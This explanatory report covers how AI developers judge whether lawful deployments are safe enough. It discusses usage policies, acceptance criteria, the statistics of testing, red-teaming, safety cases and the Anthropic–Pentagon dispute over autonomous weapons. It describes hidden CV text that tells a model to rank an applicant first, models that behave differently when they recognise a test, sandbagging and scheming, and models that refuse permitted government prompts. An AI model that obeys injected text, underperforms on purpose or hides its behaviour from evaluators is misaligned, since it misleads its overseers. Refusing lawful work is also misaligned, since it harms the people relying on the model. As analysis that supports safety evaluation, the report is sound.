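# How developers judge whether a lawful deployment of AI is safe enough

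## When the law permits a use and the developer must still decide

At least two organisations usually handle an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it affects anyone. The developer builds the model or system and sets the terms on which others may use it. The deployer, such as a hospital, an army or an employer, uses it for a particular purpose. Often no law specifies how reliably the system must perform for either of them. A lawful use, meaning one that no law in force forbids, can therefore still be unsafe, and the developer has to decide whether to allow it, attach conditions or refuse.

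### Why a lawful use can be unsafe

Legislators mostly regulate what people do and for what purpose. They forbid fraud, discrimination and unlicensed medical practice, whatever tools the offender uses. For some products, such as aircraft and medical devices, they also require technical certification. But a general-purpose model can do tasks as different as drafting letters and ranking loan applicants, and legislators have rarely set a numerical limit on how often such a model may be wrong.

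Suppose a supermarket chain wants to rank job applications with a large language model. Anti-discrimination law forbids the chain from rejecting people for their race or sex, but it does not usually limit the share of good applicants the model may rank at the bottom because their CVs have an unusual layout. A process that loses 1 good applicant in 200 this way may well be better than the one the chain had before, while a process that loses 1 in 5 is bad but may be just as lawful.

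The phrase "lawful use" became prominent in early 2026 through a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the developer Anthropic. In *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, called lawfulness a floor that leaves open whether adequate technical safety standards exist. It pointed out that the most advanced models behave probabilistically and break easily under adversarial attack, and that their developers lack mature methods of testing them for high-stakes national security work. The piece is a short commentary without data of its own, but its distinction between lawful and safe does not depend on data.

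US government purchasing rules show the same gap. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause with an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Tech Policy Press read the clause as extending the "all lawful use" standard to civilian contracts. After industry objected, the GSA's next draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the final clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. A contractor could make those efforts and still deliver a model that errs too often for a particular task, which may be why the government also kept the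 right to test the model and to suspend its use at any time.

### What the developer knows and what the deployer knows

In the supermarket example, the developer knows how the model did in general tests, which kinds of input it handles poorly, what other customers have tried to do with it and when a new version will come out. The developer does not know that a third of the chain's applications arrive as phone photographs of handwritten forms, or that store managers never read past the first ten names on the list. The chain knows both, but it may not know that the model reads handwriting poorly or notice that last week's update changed the ranking.

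Neither the developer nor the employer can assess the danger alone. The developer could measure how often the model misreads a form, but it would also need to know that the managers stop after ten names, which is why a misread form can lose someone a job.

Real supply chains often involve more companies. One may develop a model, another host it and a third build it into the finished product, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes. Under the GSA clause, the contractor that delivers the product is responsible for it even when the contractor does not control the model, and may depend on the model's provider to report changes and security incidents.

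### The developer's options

Developers make most of these decisions in advance through a usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a system. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of 30 developers, listed 127 distinct restrictions and found that the number and kind varied widely between developers. One company might allow the supermarket's project while another forbids it.

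A developer can allow a use freely, allow it under conditions, restrict who gets access, or refuse it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both revised their policies in October 2026, and the two policies contain examples of each option.

Most ordinary uses need no special precautions. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* effective from 12 November 2026 allows a customer to have Claude explain how an illness or an investment works, or summarise documents for internal use, without having an expert check the result.

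Ranking job candidates falls into one of eleven areas, along with credit, housing and insurance, where Anthropic attaches conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the customer acts on it. The applicant must also be told that AI played a part. Where a model controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and the limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, likewise forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review.

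Where the law permits, Anthropic lets customers skip human review for certain decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full. A reduced payment still needs a reviewer. The review requirement seems to depend more on how much a mistake would harm the person than on how likely a mistake is. Neither company states how often its model may err in these areas. They leave that judgement to the customer and the human reviewer. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rankings in a morning formally meets the requirement but catches few errors, so this approach works only if reviewers have enough time and skill.

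Developers allow some uses only for selected customers. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which applicants can get access with adjusted safeguards (measures that prevent or limit harm, such as filters or required confirmations). OpenAI requires prior review and approval for national security, intelligence and police work. It may also exempt a partner from other restrictions after considering who the partner is, what it plans to do, which safeguards apply and what it commits to.

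Developers also prohibit some uses outright, and many of these prohibitions go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI rules out real-money gambling and political campaigning, though both are legal in many countries. Anthropic does not let customers use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest.

The Federation of American Scientists argued that a company's "red lines" are mostly signals unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. TechTarget's *Business vs provider AI software restrictions to know* explains that a provider can change its usage policy on its own at any time, while changing a contract requires both parties to agree. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the GSA clause takes precedence, within limits, over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. A developer therefore cannot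 rely on its usage policy alone to maintain a restriction under a contract with that clause.

### Three grounds for refusing

A developer may turn down a lawful use because the system may fail at the task, because people may misuse it, or because the developer objects to the purpose even if the system works. The developer can tell these reasons apart by imagining a system that never makes a mistake. Worries about failure would disappear, but an objection to the purpose would not change. Worries about misuse would probably grow, since flawless forgeries, for example, are more dangerous than clumsy ones.

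The supermarket's lost applicants are an example of failure. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a real case of misuse, in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Nothing in that description suggests that the model malfunctioned. Anthropic's rule against picking out content for a government to censor is most naturally read as an objection to purpose. Such work may be lawful in the country that orders it, and a more accurate model would only make the censorship more thorough.

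Each ground for refusing a deployment calls for different evidence. Tests can show how often a system fails at its task. To assess the risk of misuse, a developer needs to know who its customers are and whether its safeguards withstand people who try to get around them. Test results can't settle whether a purpose is acceptable. Most of what follows concerns failure at the task, where testing is most useful and a developer can reverse a refusal once the system improves.

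Real decisions often mix all three grounds. OpenAI forbids customers to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. One could defend that rule by doubting that software can read emotions from a face or voice, by fearing what a vindictive manager would do with the results, or by holding that employers have no business knowing how their staff feel. OpenAI does not state which reason it relies on. The reason would matter if someone built a system that read emotions accurately, because only the first defence would then fail. A developer that dislikes a purpose may find it easier to talk about reliability, which sounds neutral, but when the error rate falls it must either allow the use or admit its real objection.

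### The usual order of a decision

A careful developer defines the use, tests the system, adds safeguards, tests again, decides whether to deploy it, monitors it, and withdraws it if necessary. Developers do not always follow this order, and they may return to an earlier step because of something they discover at a later one.

Defining the use means saying what the system will do, for whom, and what happens after it produces an answer. "Help with recruitment" is too vague to test, but "rank applications for shop-floor jobs, in English and Spanish, for a recruiter who reads every one" is specific enough. Having a recruiter read every application also rules out some dangers.

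The next step is a pre-deployment evaluation, a planned test of what a system can do or how often it fails. The chain could have experienced recruiters independently judge last year's applications, then run the model on them and count the candidates the recruiters considered good but the model ranks low. Ordinary test cases will miss some weaknesses, so developers add red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. A red-teamer might hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank that candidate first.

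OpenAI allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards unless it has authorised them. A deployer can therefore measure accuracy on its own applications, but it may need the developer's agreement before trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

Suppose the tests show that the model ranks handwritten forms badly and obeys the hidden text. The chain can send handwritten forms straight to a recruiter and strip hidden text from the files. It then has to test again, because the system has changed. The second round should include the recruiter, who may overrule good rankings, accept bad ones, or slow down so much that the chain saves nothing.

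Whoever decides then compares the results with a standard, preferably one set before anyone saw them. A developer can also choose a staged release, which starts small and widens as evidence comes in. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full model of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse such as fake news, and released successively larger versions instead, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. Before releasing the largest version that November, OpenAI had said that malicious use of a smaller one, or a research partner's findings, could change its plan.

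The developer of a general-purpose model cannot take every use through these steps, because it will never hear of most uses. OpenAI once required customers to get approval for each application before launch, but it ended that requirement in October 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies. The following month it also stopped requiring customers to register applications and said that it would look for violations by automated and manual means. For most customers, OpenAI's check now came after launch instead of before it. When a developer checks only after launch, only the deployer is in a position to test the particular use beforehand.

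Monitoring shows how the system performs outside the test. Anthropic watches for breaches of its policy and may warn a customer, slow or limit its access, or cut it off. This scrutiny can extend to the deployer's users, and the law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a business running a customer chatbot on Claude may be exposed to its own users' conduct. A developer can also use what it finds to change the rules, as Anthropic did when it drew on a year of observed misuse for its 2026 revision. But a developer that watches for forbidden conduct may not notice when a permitted use fails, because a model that ranks good applicants last breaks no rule and triggers no alarm. The chain has to look for such failures itself, for example by having a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications every month.

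If the sample contains too many good applicants, the chain should stop using the ranking. To do that, it needs another way to sort applications that it can return to immediately, and recruiters who still know how to use it.

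## What counts as safe enough, and what tests can show

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set before the deployment decision, that a system must meet to be deployed. The supermarket chain could require that its model reject no more than 1% of good applicants, or only that it reject fewer of them than the recruiters do now. The same model can meet one condition and fail the other, so the chain has to choose between them before a test can show whether the model is safe enough.

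### Kinds of acceptance criterion

The simplest criterion is a fixed limit on failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The best argument for a fixed limit is that a developer cannot relax it when a competitor's product is worse, and outsiders can check the system against it. But somebody has to choose the limit, and it does not depend on what people will do without the system. It may therefore keep out a mediocre system and leave a worse process in place.

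A developer can avoid that mistake by comparing the system with a baseline, usually a human or the present way of doing the task. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, GAMAB, short for a French phrase meaning "overall at least as good". Its strongest justification is that refusing a better system also harms the people whom the old process will go on failing. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of baseline. A model may do better than recruiters at the end of a long shift but worse than the same recruiters in the morning. An overall comparison can also hide a change in who suffers the errors, for instance if the model makes fewer mistakes in total but nearly all of them on handwritten forms.

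Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to what would exist without it. Developers often use this criterion when a system replaces nothing in particular. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if library books and videos already explain it, and refusing to answer would inconvenience locksmiths and do little to stop burglars. But if each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, small increases can add up to a large rise in total risk without any release failing the test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

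The developer can also ask whether benefits outweigh harms. This takes full account of what a system does well, which matters when people have no good alternative. For example, a translation tool that sometimes makes bad mistakes may still be worth having where no interpreter is available. But someone has to put benefits and harms on one scale, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to measure. Total benefits can also exceed total harms when one party gets the benefit and another bears the harm, as when the chain saves wages and the applicant at the bottom of the list loses a job.

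The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a risk typically meets this standard once the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. ALARP has the advantage of requiring improvements even to a system that already beats the baseline. If removing hidden text from CVs takes a programmer one afternoon, the chain has to do it. But the organisation paying for a safeguard often decides whether it is practicable, and a system may remain dangerous after its owner has taken every practicable measure. Many industries therefore combine ALARP with a fixed limit on risk that a system must not exceed, whatever the cost of meeting it.

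### When the criteria disagree

Suppose the chain's recruiters make a serious error, such as rejecting a clearly qualified person, on 3% of applications, and the model does so on 2%. The model passes a comparison with the recruiters' baseline but fails a fixed limit of 1%. On 10,000 applications a year, it would make 200 serious errors, which is 100 fewer than the recruiters and 100 more than the limit allows.

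Enforcing the limit would deny 100 more applicants a fair chance every year the old process continues. But if the developer could get the model's error rate down to 1% by spring, a refusal might be the quickest way to make that happen. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") also requires asking whether the risk can reasonably be reduced further. A second reader for borderline cases might remove half the model's errors at little cost, and if so, the chain should add one before debating the limit.

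Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have not agreed on what counts as safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues found that these developers differ in whether they assess marginal risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Most developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a decision to withhold a model, although ability is only a rough proxy for the probability and severity of harm. Meta uses its thresholds mainly to decide when to stop a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to trigger specific safeguards.

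The review also found that developers often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to allow for poor tests, weak safeguards and later improvements in the model. It found that they tend to judge each risk separately, too, without saying when several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. As long as each company chooses its own criterion, two companies can both call a model safe enough and mean different things. Aviation avoids some of this inconsistency because the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Open Problems* appeared in April 2026 and developers revise their frameworks often, so some details may have changed.

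### Expected harm

A failure rate alone does not tell the developer how much damage to expect. For that, the developer needs a product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity of each failure

The number of uses is easy to overlook. If the model lowers the cost of ranking so much that the chain starts screening 30,000 applications a year instead of 10,000, a 2% error rate produces 600 serious errors, twice as many as the recruiters used to make. Whether the chain then does more harm depends on whether the additional 20,000 people would otherwise have had any chance.

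Severity causes more trouble, because an average can hide a disaster. A million failures that cost £10 each have the same expected harm as one failure that costs £10 million, but a company that can refund the small losses may not survive the large one. The formula fails for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) eases the problem. That seems only partly right, since no safeguard is disproportionately expensive if it reduces the chance of an infinite loss.

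### The rule of three

Testing is most useful for estimating the failure rate, and developers most like to report zero failures. A short calculation shows how much evidence that result provides.

Let *p* be the true probability that the system fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester now looks for the failure rate at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

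(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate could still pass all *n* trials, but it would do so less than one time in twenty.

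Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Drug regulators also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, because it gives an upper bound and the true rate may be far lower.

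If an AI system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people then use the system 2 million times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 6,000 failures. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same mathematics to published AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result leaves an upper bound of 0.57%. The largest test in the comparison has 2,100 prompts and leaves 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often an unsafe system would pass by luck:

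| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred trials are therefore enough to catch a system that fails once in a hundred uses, but very unlikely to catch one that fails once in ten thousand. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research lab, but anyone can check these figures with a calculator.

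Developers can also use the rule to work out which fixed limits they can verify by testing. Verifying a limit of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and verifying a limit of one in a million takes 3 million. Verifying the aviation figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. A similar calculation gives the number of miles a driverless car would have to cover to show that it is safe.

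### Why real tests show less

The rule of three assumes that the tester drew the trials at random from real use, which AI developers can rarely do. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because the tests are supposed to resemble attacks rather than ordinary use. Kaur also had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But finding no failures on one kind of input doesn't limit how often the system might fail on another, unless the tester has a reason to think it behaves similarly on both.

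Suppose the supermarket's model passes 1,000 trials on typed CVs, but a third of the real applications are photographs of handwritten forms, on which the model fails 6% of the time. Its failure rate in use will be at least 2%, more than six times the bound that the test seemed to establish.

The trials may also depend on one another. Test authors often write one prompt and produce many variations of it, and a model that handles the original correctly will probably handle most of the variations too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations in each family and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family agree. With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the test is about as informative as 294 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%, and the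 possible failures in 2 million uses rise from 6,000 to about 20,000. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a test with no failures less informative.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, which complicates testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, matched the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt 92.5% of the time. Even a majority verdict can hide risk, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer in 4 of 20 runs still counts as safe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model may give an unsafe answer to a prompt only about once in a million attempts, which a tester who samples ten answers will almost certainly miss.

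Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a phenomenon researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent the difference, though it may not affect their behaviour. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, provide stronger evidence. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

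The effect of test awareness may be small for many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 5 of 25 models showed a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals in runs where a model mentioned being tested, but suspicious-looking prompts could cause both. Developers therefore cannot assume that awareness ruins every test. However, it could make a model look safer than it is, and adding more test prompts of the same kind would not correct that bias.

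Even a perfect measurement of the model might not describe the product. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results.

### What red-teaming adds

An evaluation with a fixed set of cases measures a rate, such as how many qualified applicants the model ranks too low. Red-teaming tests whether a particular failure exists. If hiding instructions in a CV works on a red-teamer's fortieth attempt, this does not show that the model fails on one CV in 40, because the red-teamer chose the attempts, learned from each one and stopped after succeeding. The chain has still learned that applicants can cheat in this way, which a thousand ordinary CVs would not have revealed.

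If a tester can reproduce a failure, the system is capable of it. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. The value of that trial depends on how well the procedure distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team would break 90% of both, its failure is not evidence either way. A developer can test its red-teamers by having them attack a system with a known flaw. Kaur found that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report the red-teamers' success rate.

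What one failure shows depends on which failure rates the tester thought plausible. If the chain wants to know whether a model fails on 1% of cases or on 0.5%, one failure in 520 trials is good news, since a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is a warning, because it is more likely at the higher rate.

Red-teaming has a mixed record. Ziosi and colleagues write that it depends heavily on skill, often lacks rigour and regularly misses failures that appear after release. They cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Outside attackers have more time than a developer's team, and those who can keep trying need to succeed only once.

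### The parts of a safety case

A developer with test results, red-team findings and a list of safeguards still has to explain why these justify deploying the system. It can do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now write them for particular risks.

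The central part of a safety case is a precise claim. For the supermarket, it might be that this version of the model will lose no more than 1% of good applicants over the next year when ranking shop-floor applications in English and Spanish for a recruiter who reads every one. The claim has to define its terms, including who counts as a good applicant. The case then describes the system, with any filters and tools around the model, and the setting, including who uses the output and who can overrule it.

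The argument divides the main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. One might be that the model reads typed CVs accurately, and another that every handwritten form reaches a recruiter. The author also has to list the ways the system could cause harm and the doubts that could overturn the argument, and explain why the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, is acceptable. The case also needs an expiry date or a list of changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model version or a decision to stop reading every application.

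Writing out a safety case exposes gaps that test scores alone would hide, but it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technologies, may create a false sense of security when risks are poorly understood.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a new model. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then presented test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

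Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, assessed the evidence and built three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no other contact with the company.

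The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they found that the main claim lacked essential definitions. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether the argument covered the model alone or included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

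The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither failure depended on anyone hiding anything. These examples are limited evidence, because both were accidents, DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate deception, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, so it must also cover a misaligned model that makes one destructive change openly.

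The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack that ability in actual use. They concluded the same about situational awareness. One counter-argument was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. The other two were that human overseers may not keep up with a fast system that produces large amounts of work, and that tests of a product cannot replace evidence about how the organisation builds and supervises it. The reviewers also noted that the case could soon become outdated, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are therefore working to improve it.

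The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the release of Gemini 2.5. The model card, DeepMind's public summary of the model, cites the case and reports that an experimental version had not reached the alert threshold for any critical capability. That suggests the case informed the decision. But a version of DeepMind's safety framework published after both documents describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its capability levels in that area as illustrative, which suggests the case was a research exercise. The reviewers judged the case by the standard appropriate to a deployment decision. Many of the gaps they found are weaknesses in the grounds for the release if DeepMind relied on the case to make that decision, but unfinished work if DeepMind wrote it as research.

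## Fully autonomous weapons: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. If its software mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, nobody gets a chance to overrule it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude in such weapons. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department the same week.

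### From the contract to the designations

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It draws on emails, sworn declarations and the Department of War's files. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

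Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do. The Department did not object to the restrictions at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

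In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department now told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Department contract to buy AI services.

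From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not consider Claude safe for either use. In an email of 15 January, he explained that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

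Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

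Amodei publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Michael, whose memorandum gave the reasons, had described the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

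### Anthropic's argument about reliability

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and he thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the Department on research to make the AI systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

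He also argued that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. A soldier who sees a man lower his rifle and raise his hands understands that the man is surrendering. A model may have correctly classified him as an armed fighter a moment earlier, but attacking him now would still be wrong, so a better image classifier would not necessarily solve this problem.

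According to the court record, large language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and the danger grows when they act with little or no supervision. In a weapon, either failure may kill people, and every weapon using the same model may make the same mistake.

Anthropic told the Department that its view of Claude's reliability rested on the model's training and testing. But neither Amodei's statement nor Judge Lin's order contains a figure for how often Claude chooses the wrong target, a description of a targeting test, or an error rate at which Anthropic would agree to the use. Without a published acceptance criterion, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim, and the Department could not know what result would satisfy the company.

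One can defend Anthropic by arguing that whoever wants to deploy a weapon should have to show that it works, which would be difficult. By the rule of three, verifying a limit of one wrongful attack in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the actual war, against an enemy who changes uniforms, hides vehicles in barns and learns what confuses the software. Although Anthropic's doubt is still a judgement, it is therefore reasonable even without numbers.

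A more serious weakness is that Amodei praised the judgement of professional troops but did not compare their error rate with Claude's. Soldiers also kill the wrong people, especially when they are tired or frightened. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes in the same situations, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

Reliability still seems to be the main reason for the refusal. Most of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if Claude never chose a wrong target and could recognise a surrender. He objects to mass domestic surveillance mainly because of his values. He considers it incompatible with democracy and thinks that any of it that is legal is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but greater accuracy would not resolve the main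 objection.

Anthropic did not entirely separate the two kinds of reason. It told the court that giving up the limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values". A sceptical official could conclude that the company would find a new objection once Claude became reliable. A published criterion would also have helped address that suspicion.

### The Department's case

To a commander, a model that refuses a lawful order has failed. If a ship's crew relies on software to intercept incoming missiles, and the software doesn't fire because it classifies the interception as forbidden autonomous warfare, the crew may die because of a safeguard. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the government, wrote that the Department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might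 "fail to engage". A reliability test for a weapon therefore has to count failures to act as well as wrongful attacks. A developer that considers only wrongful attacks may make the weapon more dangerous to the forces using it.

The Department had some evidence for this fear. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the conservative site RedState in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). No commander would want to call Anthropic during an attack, but Michael added that, at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders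 had said the Department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

Judge Lin found these incidents less worrying. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the overseas operation, and Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection to it. The judge also found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. All this counts against the idea that Anthropic had interfered or planned to. But the Department could still worry about an unclear contractual limit, because an officer who misjudges it may discover the mistake only when the software is needed.

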